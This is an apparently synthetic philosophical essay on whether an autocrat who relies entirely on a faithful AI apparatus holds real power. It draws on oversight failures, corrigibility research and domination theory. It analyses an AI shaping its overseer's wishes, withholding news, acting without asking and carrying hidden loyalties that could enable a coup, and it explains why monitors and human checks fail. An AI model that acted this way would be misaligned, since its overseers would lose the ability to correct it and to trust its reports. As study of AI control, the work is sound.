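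*What Success Might Look Like* warns that AI systems may become sycophantic if their only feedback is what a user liked in the moment. It proposes that other people review the systems' actions much later. An autocrat would find this hard to arrange because the reviewers would be his own officials, who would have the usual reasons officials have to praise whatever had pleased him.

He may also gradually stop asking questions. The economic models of delegation suggest that a ruler has little reason to study the plans of an apparatus that nearly always serves him well. He might ask twenty questions a day in the first year and two in the tenth. By then he would know less about what to ask and rely more on the apparatus to report whatever mattered.

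### What faithfulness rules out

Whether Christiano's definition of alignment forbids the apparatus to shape the ruler's wishes depends on how one understands "what he wants".

Faithfulness could mean that the apparatus tries to fulfil the ruler's wishes, whatever they are. It might then do best by changing those wishes. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of reconciling the neighbours in the province and a 95 per cent chance of keeping them quiet. If it can get the ruler to want quiet instead of reconciliation, it more than doubles its chance of satisfying him. Pettit's prisoner becomes content in the same way, by learning to prefer prison. The essay about Alice and Bob rules this out with a separate principle, that developers must train AI systems from the start not to control people to make their feedback more predictable, as social media recommender systems do. This principle would be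 unnecessary if faithfulness already excluded such control.

Alternatively, the apparatus could try to bring about the particular things he wants now. Making him want quiet would then not help, because it would not reconcile the neighbours. This is closer to what people usually mean by a faithful servant, but it gives the apparatus a reason to withhold news that would change what he wants. Suppose that in the eighth week rebels dig up his father's grave. If the ruler hears about it, he will want some of them dead. An apparatus pursuing only his original order, to end the unrest without bloodshed, would do best to keep the news from him.

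The ruler would be furious if he found out that the system had kept the news about his father's grave from him. He has wishes about how he forms his wishes, and one of them is surely to hear such news. A faithful system must serve these wishes too, so it tells him. If he then orders executions, he is responsible for them.

Intent alignment therefore forbids the apparatus to shape the ruler's wishes in ways it can tell he would object to. This would rule out nearly everything Sejanus did. But it cannot forbid all shaping, because every page, even a blank one, influences what the ruler wants. He has no view on many of the choices that fall between manipulation and plain reporting. He minds if the apparatus lies to him, but he has probably never considered whether it should first mention the 57 detainees who went back to work or the three who made speeches. He can hardly judge the choices made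 on a particular morning either, because he sees only the page the apparatus wrote, unless he has another source to compare it with.

He could leave the apparatus fewer such choices by giving it rules for writing the reports. He could require it to begin every page with what had gone worst, include the same ten figures each day, and explain what would have to be true for his current policy to be a mistake. He can understand these rules, and a fixed list would stop the apparatus from choosing new figures to suit each week's events. But he would not see anything he had not thought to include, such as whether neighbours still trusted each other, and he would have chosen the figures based on what he had come to care about through reading earlier reports.

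## Checking, overruling and stopping a system one cannot follow

Even if the apparatus's reports have shaped his wishes, the ruler can still refuse a measure, reverse it or halt the whole campaign, which Childeric III could not do. If the apparatus would stop anything he told it to stop, he seems to have available control over everything it does, and perhaps he has had no reason to use it.

But control is available only if using it would succeed. Suppose the apparatus is quieting a town by setting neighbours against each other, and the ruler would hate this if he knew. His right to stop it is worth something only if:

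- he gets a sign that something is wrong;
- he gets it early enough to act;
- his command to stop works;
- he can live with the situation after the stop.

To intervene successfully, the autocrat must notice a problem, act in time, give a command that works and face a tolerable aftermath, so the chances multiply. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of noticing, a 50 per cent chance of being in time if he does, a command that always works, and a 60 per cent chance of a tolerable aftermath. His chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 3 per cent. With a disloyal apparatus that ignored half his commands, it would be 1.5 per cent. Perfect obedience doubles his chance, but raising his chance of noticing to 50 per cent would multiply it by five. These numbers are invented, but obedience alone can't help him much on any issue where he notices little.

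Faithfulness guarantees only that an AI system will carry out the ruler's commands. That is a real gain over human officials, since Frederick the Great knew that his serfs were not free and still could not get his officials to act. But it does not guarantee that the ruler will know in time that a command is needed. He would certainly notice deaths, for example, but by then he could only prevent more.

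thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it in practice have still lost it. Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the ruler's order would come too late to keep the neighbours on good terms, he has lost control of that outcome, although the apparatus has taken nothing from him.

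It also helps to distinguish control from oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) finds that writers on AI and law often conflate the two. One work it discusses treats control as direct human action and oversight as a broader supervisory role. By that standard, the ruler oversees the province when he reads his page each morning, but he controls it only if something on the page could lead him to give an order that makes a difference.

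### Two aircraft in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when people can command a system but do little else to control it. Patriot tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends whether to fire. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon for destroying air defences. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the soldiers acted on the computer's recommendation and believed they were defending themselves.

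In a second incident, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot destroyed it too. The two incidents killed three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

American Patriot units fired on eleven targets in that phase of the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. A crew that always refused to fire would have spared both aircraft but let nine missiles through. The soldiers could hold fire whenever they liked, but this was useful only if they could tell the aircraft from the missiles before a missile reached them.

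Investigators disagreed about what went wrong. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and difficulty combining data from different sensors, SpaceNews reported. In a briefing, the Army pointed to training. The officers in charge had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

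In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on such systems. He concludes, in a line that Breaking Defense quotes, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In practice, the computer decides whether to fire, even though the decision is formally the crew's.

*Machine Failing* (2024) does not deny that operators made mistakes, but it puts more weight on decisions that senior procurement officials and contractors made about software long before the war. It traces the same pattern in three other cases, including the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If it is right, decisions that other people made years earlier largely determined what the operators could notice. Much may also depend on what the ruler arranged before the unrest began, such as which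 figures he would see and whether anybody taught him to read them.

The Patriot of 2003 was far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, and its crews had much less time than a ruler with eleven weeks. The comparison is still useful because the Patriot had no aims that competed with those of its crews. It misidentified objects in the sky, as a faithful AI system may misjudge what the ruler wants. The soldiers later found out what they had hit, but the ruler might never find out about the mistake.

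### People whose job is to catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm's decisions or recommendations. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. The policies can also do harm, because human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit their evidence for public review. The research behind Green's conclusion mostly concerned older and simpler tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

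In experiments with newer systems, supervisors have also missed errors. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The errors misled them even though they knew medicine and could ignore the advice. The study was small, and the doctors had only 75 minutes for all six cases.

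In a larger experiment the same year, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A ruler who has to propose something better whenever he refuses a measure will probably refuse fewer, and one whom the apparatus has served well for years is unlikely to be a sceptic. Persuasion experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 similarly found that people could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

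Better supervisors would help only to a limited extent. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines cases of people trusting automated systems too readily and finds that interface design contributes to this even among highly trained users such as pilots.

All these supervisors had a fixed task with right and wrong answers. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own give a supervisor less to check against. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit such systems badly, because the systems are meant to work largely without people. Their opening example is an experiment in which the company Anthropic had its model Claude try to run an office vending machine at a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, partly because Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes for less than they cost.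 The loss showed up in the accounts, so anyone could see that something was wrong. The ruler can likewise count deaths, but he has no similar record that would show a loss of trust between neighbours.

A second AI system can check the first one's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

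### A chief executive at one fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, has made the most direct case that people could not control AI systems far more capable than themselves. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to comprehend a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people could not have this level of control over superintelligent AI, and that a state that built such a system would not control it for long.

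Aguirre's paper makes three arguments. The first is that control is adversarial by nature, so people would be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. The second is that competition between companies and countries, along with the savings from delegation, undermines whatever controls people design. The third, which matters most here, is that even a perfectly aligned system would be so far ahead of people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be "either impossible or meaningless".

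He illustrates it with a human chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of her company. A year at the company is about a week for her. If she sleeps for eight hours, nearly seventeen days pass at the office. If she thinks about a question for ten minutes, her staff wait more than eight hours.

Clark, in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, singles out what happens next as the persuasive part. The staff mean well, but they can't run a business this way, so they develop procedures for working around her. For example, they might first let department heads sign contracts that would otherwise lapse while she was at lunch. Then they might send her only the large questions, and later only the large questions that can wait. Each step is a sensible way of serving her, but together they leave her deciding very little.

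For the ruler the speeds are reversed, because the apparatus thinks faster than he does. If it thinks fifty times as fast, it does more than ten years' worth of thinking during the eleven-week campaign, and fifty days' worth between one morning's page and the next.

### What remains when nobody resists

Much of *Control Inversion* does not apply to a faithful apparatus. Aguirre supports his case with evidence that AI systems already deceive people, pretend to be aligned and resist shutdown, but the apparatus is assumed to do none of these things, so none of his adversarial argument applies. His argument from competition is weaker here because the ruler faces one province and no rival army, although he may still hand over more work to save himself trouble.

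Aguirre himself separates the adversarial problem from the rest in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview. He distinguishes being safe from being in control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but nobody thinks the children control them. A boss can control employees who disagree with nearly everything she believes. Aguirre then imagines working for someone while running a thousand times faster than they do. They could not control him against his will, and even if he wanted them to, he would have to wait hours or days for each piece of feedback. If they asked him to invent a fusion reactor, he would want to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but he would probably make many such decisions himself rather than wait for an answer.

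So a willing system still leaves a problem, and it affects Aguirre's five properties differently.

| Property | What a faithful apparatus supplies | What the ruler may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Honest explanations | The ability to follow them, or the time |
| Changing its goals | It adopts the new goal at once | A reason to think the old goal needs changing |
| Boundaries on behaviour | It keeps to them at any speed | The concepts to describe what he wants to rule out |
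| Overriding decisions | It complies | Knowledge of which decision to override, before it takes effect |
| Emergency shutdown | It stops | A province that can do without it |

Boundaries are the most effective form of control here, because the ruler can set them in advance and does not have to keep up with the system. The apparatus follows the instruction "without bloodshed" at all times, however slowly he reads. The chief executive could likewise forbid her company to sell weapons, and a loyal company would follow that rule while she slept. This counts against the claim that alignment leaves control *meaningless*. Although she has no control over which contracts her staff sign this week, she still controls whether the company sells weapons, which may matter to her more.

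Aguirre also makes a comparison that is much worse for the ruler, asking the reader to imagine being a new AI loyally committed to carrying out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. The AI will still have to make many judgement calls alone, and Aguirre doubts that the fern is really in control.

The executive, unlike the fern, is only slow. If the company stopped for a year and sent her the files, she could read them and make a competent decision, so she lacks what Morriss calls ableness. Slowing the system down would therefore help her but not the fern, which has no wishes about most of what its servant does and no way to acquire any. The ruler has both problems to some degree. He could probably learn enough to choose between bread and jobs, but some effects of the campaign may be as far beyond him as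 a contract is beyond a fern.

### Asking first

A faithful system could wait for the ruler before doing anything he might object to, unlike the staff who work around their slow executive. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a property of this kind called corrigibility, which they describe as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. They mathematically define one variant, shutdown instructability, and prove that it implies appropriate behaviour at shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

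Such an apparatus could give the ruler two of the things he lacks, a sign and time, by flagging a measure and holding it back until he answers. An AI system might not be impatient, whereas Aguirre's remark about the fusion reactor depends on the servant finding waiting intolerable, as impatient people do.

The province might not be able to wait, however. If two crowds are going to meet at the station tomorrow and the ruler takes three days to answer a question, waiting for his answer means letting them meet. The apparatus could partly solve this by acting first and asking afterwards when it can undo the action, and waiting for his answer before doing anything permanent, such as an execution. It can restore a bus timetable in a day, for example, or send the flour somewhere else next week. This seems a good rule, and a busy king could have used it with his ministers, but some actions that look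 reversible have lasting effects. Friendships that depended on meeting at the station may not recover when the old timetable returns.

His attention is also limited. Suppose he gives the apparatus two hours a day, at ten minutes a question. In eleven weeks he can answer 924 questions, enough for less than a quarter of 4,000 measures. At one question a week, as with the fern, he could answer eleven. The apparatus therefore has to choose which questions to ask, and it would presumably ask about the measures he is most likely to object to.

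That leaves about 3,000 measures he never hears about. Even if the apparatus estimates the risks perfectly, and each measure has only a 1 per cent chance of being one he would have stopped, he would have stopped about 30 of them. Perhaps he can put up with 30, since a human government would surely do far more that he disliked.

The greater difficulty is that the apparatus may be wrong about the risks, since it uses the same understanding of the ruler to decide what to do and what to ask him about. In the blind veto case, the mistake that leads it to set neighbours against each other also gives it no reason to tell him. Flagging therefore works best when the apparatus detects its own uncertainty, and it does not catch confident mistakes.

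It can also fail if each small step counts as a separate measure, because none of several thousand steps may be worth a question on its own. A job offer to one young man is unobjectionable, and so is the next. The ruler might object only to the result, a town that all the young men have left, so the apparatus would have to recognise that the offers taken together deserve a question.

People usually want a right to overrule as protection against a servant's misunderstanding, and the right gives little protection if they depend on the servant to tell them when to use it. A defender of the ruler will reply that kings also depended on secretaries to decide which letters they needed to see, and those kings still ruled. If the AI system brings the ruler what he would have wanted to see, it serves his will in the questions it puts to him as in its other work. That is true, but a king had some protection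 that this ruler may lack, because the king's secretary shared his concepts and would be shocked by roughly the same letters.

The ruler can reduce this dependence by using some of his time to examine measures drawn at random instead of those the apparatus selects. Suppose he would have stopped 30 of the 3,000 unflagged measures, and he examines 100 of the 3,000 at random. He then has a 64 per cent chance of coming across at least one of the 30. If he would recognise only one in five of them as a measure to stop, his chance of catching any falls to about 18 per cent. This is a real check because the apparatus's mistakes about him do not affect which measures are drawn, although the apparatus still writes the description of each one.

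He could also have a second AI system, built by different people, flag measures for him to check. Unlike the debate between two systems discussed earlier, this would not require him to judge an argument he cannot follow, because a flag only tells him where to look. If each system missed one objectionable measure in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. If both had learned what he wants from the same record of his past decisions, they would tend to make the same mistakes and might together miss nearly one in ten. For example, the pardons he gave in port towns because he needed the dockers could mislead both systems.

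### After the stop

Suppose that in the sixth week the ruler sees in time that something is wrong, and the apparatus stops when he orders it to. The next morning the flour lorries are still in their depots because nobody has told the drivers where to go, and the police stations have no lists of who is on duty. The old bus timetable comes back into force, so the two crowds meet at the station again, and some of the people the apparatus released in the fourth week are there to speak to them.

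Stopping a plan halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. The apparatus may have released those people only because it had already arranged for the crowds not to meet. The ruler cannot tell which measures depend on which, so he cannot safely stop the ones he dislikes and keep the rest. He could ask the apparatus, but then he would be relying on its account of the plan to decide what to stop.

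A ruler's right to stop his AI systems gives him power over their decisions only to the extent that he could bear to use it. Pilots, for example, have working switches that shut down both engines in flight, but these don't give them a useful way to disagree with the autopilot.

A disloyal minister might exploit this by making himself indispensable and hinting at what would happen if he left. The apparatus makes no threats, but if the ruler asks what stopping it would do, an honest answer may be that thousands of people would go without bread, and this will deter him as effectively as a threat. No one intends the pressure on him, so he cannot relieve it by finding someone more loyal.

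*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The ruler has kept the right to decide, but he can replace the system only if someone in the province still knows how to deliver flour, and officials who have not done it for ten years probably don't.

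If the autocrat asks early enough, a faithful system can prepare for its own shutdown as well as obey the order to stop. It could keep two weeks' flour in every town, print a timetable that works without the system, and train clerks to run a crude version of each service. It could plan each week's measures so that they made sense even if the next week's never happened. It could also wind down over ten days instead of stopping at once, though whatever he wanted to stop might continue for some of that time.

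These precautions take money and time. Clerks produce nothing while they practise for an emergency, and a plan that the autocrat can interrupt at any point will often be slower than one he can't. The AI systems' yearly budget reports would accurately show him this. If the systems had served him well for a decade, he might decide that the money was better spent on food.

The autocrat can at least test whether he could manage without the AI systems. He could switch off one AI service in one district for a day, in a quiet month, and see whether bread still arrived. Ordering a new bus stop would show only that the systems obey him.

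## Whether power that rests on a servant's loyalty is the ruler's own

The autocrat can order a bus stop and see it built, so he knows that the AI systems obey him now. But they are his only police, army and civil service. If they were no longer disposed to obey him, his orders would have no more effect than those of Childeric III, a figurehead Merovingian king.

There are therefore two ways to test the ruler's power. The wish test is to change what he wants while keeping the apparatus the same, and see whether the outcome changes to match, much as Goldman proposed. The loyalty test is to change the apparatus's attitude to him while keeping his wishes the same, and see whether he could still get his way. If the apparatus is loyal, he passes the wish test wherever he can form a wish and the apparatus has understood it, but he may still fail the loyalty test on nearly everything.

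The small child whose parents grant her every wish also fails the loyalty test, but she fails the wish test too once her wishes vary widely enough. Her parents indulge her because her wishes have been harmless so far, and they would refuse if she wanted to play with matches. A faithful apparatus would carry out even the autocrat's dangerous wishes. People may hesitate to call the child powerful because she fails the wish test, so her case doesn't settle whether someone who fails only the loyalty test has real power.

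### Getting one's way by favour

Pettit requires a decisive preference to prevail whatever its content and not to depend on the favour of others, which they can withdraw when they please. If dependence on favour did not matter, people in a master's power could make themselves free by learning to like him, flatter him or escape his notice.

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who provides his poor subjects with food, teachers and medical care, any of which they can decline. They live well and will probably go on living well, but only because one man happens to be in the mood to provide for them. In a variation, they can secure even more by fawning on him and his family. Pettit finds this repellent, and thinks it shows why a good life that depends on favour is not enough for freedom.

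The argument applies to kings as well as subjects. If Childeric had been charming enough, Pepin might have let him choose a few bishops, but nobody would say his charm had made him a real king.

The autocrat's AI systems would carry out his orders however he treated them, so he has no reason to flatter them or hide his intentions from them. This removes much of what is degrading about depending on a master, but the systems could still stop him if they turned against him.

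### A power that nobody uses

Pettit calls being in someone's power "domination." According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), an agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The agent dominates the person if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does.

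Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* discusses an example that Pettit takes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald lets his wife Nora do nearly anything she wants, apart from eating macaroons, but he could stop her whenever he chose. Similarly, an employer who could dismiss a worker for talking about politics might let her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely, but only with his permission. The less likely he is to object, the less she has to worry, but she is in his power either way.

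The apparatus seems to dominate the autocrat more thoroughly than Torvald dominates Nora. It could remove his options by leaving the flour in the depots, or misrepresent them in everything he reads. Pettit adds that to dominate someone, an agent must know it has the means to interfere, and the apparatus presumably knows that it runs the army.

The apparatus's good service does not change this. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) considers three ways to justify a state's power over its citizens: the state might benefit them, its officials might be expert and virtuous, or the citizens might share control over it. He rejects the first two because people can be in the power of even a generous and competent state. The apparatus is also generous and competent, and the autocrat does control it, but on this view only because it lets him.

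Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, draws the same conclusion about humanity as a whole. Sparrow argues that people would be like pets with a kind owner even if a superintelligent AI cared about them. Sparrow also considers an AI that asks people what they want and does it, which is much closer to the autocrat's AI systems, but argues that this would still not be enough. People must be able to check a power that fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it.

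Sparrow allows one exception, an AI designed so that it could never want to act against people. He doubts anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he suspects that an AI with them would not really be an agent.

Luck (2024) answers the last point in *Freedom, AI and God*. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, but they are still agents. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, cannot want anything immoral or irrational, yet believers still consider him an agent. Luck also argues that God would have even more power to interfere than a friendly AI, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God does not exist.

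If the apparatus's loyalty could not change, the loyalty test would lose much of its point. A man crossing a bridge depends on the steel, but he is not in the steel's power, because steel cannot turn against him. The harder the apparatus's loyalty is to change, the more the apparatus resembles the steel rather than Torvald. However, engineers gave the apparatus its loyalty, and they can presumably change it.

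Domination also concerns freedom, and an unfree person can still have a great deal of power. A Roman emperor could recall a provincial governor at any time, but until he did, the governor's decisions about taxes and punishments bound the people of the province. Similarly, the autocrat might have power over his subjects even if his apparatus has power over him. His position is weaker than the governor's in one respect, because he needs the apparatus to carry out every order, and the governor did not need the emperor for that.

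Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks people should mainly object to ranking below other people. By that standard, the autocrat has nothing to complain about, because no person ranks above him and Kolodny holds that only human beings can stand in such a hierarchy. This may explain why no one at his court would see his life as servitude.

### Volunteers and paid servants

Sen thinks that Pettit makes too much of dependence. Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, compares three situations of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help:

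- nobody helps her, so she stays at home;
- volunteers, or helpers from a social security system, always take her out when she wants;
- well-paid servants, who have to obey her, take her out when she wants.

As Sen understands Pettit's view, the woman is unfree both when she has no help and when she has volunteers, because they might stop coming. Sen agrees that the servants give her a kind of freedom the volunteers do not. But he thinks the difference between going out and staying in is "momentous", and he objects to a theory that overlooks it. He thinks freedom has several aspects, so he wants to count both whether she can go out and whether she depends on others' goodwill to do so.

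Sen also mentions the Mughal emperor Akbar, who let his subjects follow any religion. They could not have stopped him if he had decided otherwise, but the freedom still mattered because most of them had suffered discrimination for not being Muslims.

Qizilbash suggests that one can distinguish the volunteers from the servants without adopting Pettit's theory. If the woman cannot respect herself while depending on other people's kindness, the servants make self-respect possible for her and the volunteers do not.

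Sen's distinction between going out and staying in supports the autocrat. Whatever he depends on, a ruler who gets what he wants because he wants it is in a very different position from Childeric. It is less clear whether a faithful apparatus is more like the servants or the volunteers.

In some ways the apparatus is like the servants. It does what the ruler says without expecting thanks, and it has nothing else it would rather be doing. Volunteers, by contrast, give up an afternoon they could have spent otherwise, so every outing is a kindness, and they might reasonably refuse to take the woman to a casino at three in the morning.

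But the servants would probably still obey the woman if they came to dislike her, because they need their wages, they have a contract, and she can hire somebody else. The autocrat does not pay his apparatus, cannot sue it and has nobody to replace it with. It obeys because it is trying to do what he wants. If it stopped trying, nothing else would make it obey, and in this respect it is like the volunteers.

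Perhaps a better comparison is a powered wheelchair that responds to the woman's voice. She cannot go out if it breaks, but it is not doing her a favour when it works. Her dependence on it would be fairly harmless if any of a dozen mechanics could repair it. But if only one could, and he could also make it go wherever he liked, she would have good reason to stay friendly with him. The people who can alter the autocrat's apparatus may likewise have more power over him than the apparatus itself does.

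### Telling loyalty from a good imitation

The province case assumes that the apparatus is faithful, but the ruler has to find out whether it is. Suppose he has one of two systems. One is faithful to him. The other is loyal to its chief engineer and behaves exactly as the faithful one would until the engineer wants something different. Until then, either system would calm the province, build the bus stop and give sensible answers to the ruler's questions. Someone who understood how the systems work might be able to tell them apart, but the ruler can't.

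*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work on how a small group could use AI to seize power, treats hidden loyalties as a serious danger. It says the head of an AI company could give systems loyalties that other people cannot detect. It also warns that a head of state could put AI systems loyal only to him into the armed forces. The autocrat has done roughly that. But if engineers can make a system loyal to him alone, they can presumably use the same methods to make it loyal to one of themselves.

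AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls it "all-too-plausible" that such a CEO could in effect become the world's dictator. A chief engineer with smaller ambitions might keep the autocrat as a figurehead, since a ruler who already approves nearly everything would not get in the way.

The ruler cannot check the AI system's loyalty himself. He could ask his engineers to do it, but those best able to find a hidden loyalty are also best able to put one there. He would do better to divide them into separate teams and require several teams to agree to any change to the system. A disloyal engineer would then need accomplices, any of whom might report him.

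He could also have a rival company's AI system inspect the apparatus, since the rival would not want to cover for the builders. But he would have to trust that system, and he can judge its loyalty no better than the apparatus's. If engineers had used that same system to build the apparatus, its approval would add little.

The ruler can then judge the apparatus only by its record. Suppose he first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new human treasurer is disloyal. A disloyal treasurer would have perhaps a 20 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a suspicious act, because he has debts, gets drunk and quarrels with his accomplices. If a loyal treasurer would certainly get through them, the ruler can lower his estimate to about 2 per cent after ten years without a suspicious act.

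Now suppose he begins with the same 10 per cent doubt about the apparatus. If a disloyal apparatus waiting for the right moment had a 95 per cent chance of serving ten years without fault, then after ten such years he should still put the chance of disloyalty at about 9.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why good service is weak evidence of loyalty if a disloyal apparatus would serve just as well while it waited.

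The ruler's doubts do not by themselves take away his power, just as a man with the right combination to a safe can open it even if he is unsure that the combination is right. But the man can try the combination without risk, and the ruler cannot always test his power so safely. Suppose he suspects the chief engineer. The apparatus will arrest her on his order if it is faithful to him, but if it obeys her instead, giving the order may end his rule. He may decide not to risk it, and the engineer is then safe from him even if the apparatus was faithful all along.

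### Why several checks may be no better than one

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) gives a reason to doubt that several weak checks would add up to a strong one for the ruler. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and power.

To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as monitoring a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate regularly. The system is at least trying to do its job. Rost evaluates this arrangement in six respects.

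| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict | What carries over to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for decisions | Structural failure, needs new theory | He cannot judge the reasons either, though his own right to rule is a separate matter |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the system does, question it and impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress | Most of it |
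| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, and open to dispute | Little, since a faithful apparatus accepts correction |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the system does | Structural failure, needs new theory | He can contest only what he notices |
| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure, but better institutions might help | The pressure to hand over more work |
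| Resilience | Government can go on if the system fails | Structural failure, but better institutions might help | All of it, since he has only one apparatus |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however people built the system. Subsidiarity fails, for example, because legislatures would see how well the system performed and keep giving it more to do. The boundaries of its mandate would also be unclear from the start, the system might exceed them in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and each extension could be legal.

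Rost's most useful point for the ruler is about how much the checks depend on each other. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor has to testify before legislators, whose staff economists can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target. The government can also replace the governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

A ruler's ability to understand, question and replace an AI system weakens when the system far exceeds its overseers. Because he cannot follow its reasons, he cannot tell a good answer from a bad one when he questions it, so he does not know when to replace it. Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination likewise all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system for themselves.

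Rost discusses Raz's theory that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. People could judge an AI system this way from its record, without understanding its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising approach, but points out that a very capable system would affect the measures people use to judge it, and that they might have to rely on the system itself to check whether those measures still work.

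Rost accepts that standards taken from democratic theory might seem certain to condemn such a system, but replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely meet the standard of accountability. But Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is partly true by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical. This leaves open how often a real ruler would face such a gap. The autocrat may well face one over trust between neighbours, though not over deaths.

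### The sultan and his guards

Every ruler has depended on the loyalty of others, so this reasoning may imply that no ruler's power has ever been his own. David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that "force is always on the side of the governed", so the few can rule the many only because of what people believe, for instance that the ruler has a right to their obedience. Hume thought this was true even of despots, since a sultan of Egypt who could drive his subjects like animals still had to lead his guards "like men", through their beliefs.

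An autocrat who depends on his servants' loyalty has real power as long as they are loyal, because what happens depends on what he wants. A man who keeps all his money in one bank is likewise rich today, even if the bank might fail tomorrow. If such dependence made power nominal, no sultan or emperor would ever have had real power. The word "power" would then be of little use to historians, who need it to distinguish Pepin, who governed the Franks, from Childeric, who was their king in name only.

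The loyalty test is fairer if it asks whether any existing agent could stop the ruler if it chose to. Imagining all his servants turning against him at once makes the test too strict. Pettit draws a similar distinction in his reply to Kolodny, who had argued that if unused power dominates people, everyone is always dominated, because everyone else could gang up on them. Pettit answers that a hostile group might form, but that does not mean any existing agent can interfere now. A crowd of racists in a café, for example, dominates a customer only if each knows that the others would back him up.

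A sultan with twenty commanders passes this fairer test if none of them could defeat the other nineteen. A commander who wants to depose him has to sound out the others first, and any of them may inform the sultan. When Tiberius turned against Sejanus, he could use the commander of the night watch against him. The autocrat has no separate force to use against his AI apparatus, because it runs the police too. If it turned against him, it could switch every police station to its side at once without having to persuade anyone.

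Suppose each of the sultan's 20 commanders has a 5 per cent chance of deserting in a crisis, and the sultan falls if more than half of them do. If they decide independently, his chance of falling is about one in two billion. An autocrat who relies on a single AI apparatus with the same 5 per cent chance of disobeying him has a one in twenty chance of falling.

The comparison overstates the sultan's security, because commanders do not decide independently. Each is more likely to desert if he thinks the others will, so a regime that looks secure can collapse very quickly. In December 1989, the Romanian army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu in a single day. An apparatus might also be much less likely to desert than any human commander, since it has no ambitions or grievances of its own.

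The sultan also has to make concessions to keep his guards loyal. He cannot halve their wages, disband them or order them to kill their own families, so he fails the wish test on many matters. A faithful apparatus would disband itself if the autocrat told it to. The autocrat can therefore get his way on more matters than any sultan could, but his ability to do so depends entirely on the loyalty of a single servant.

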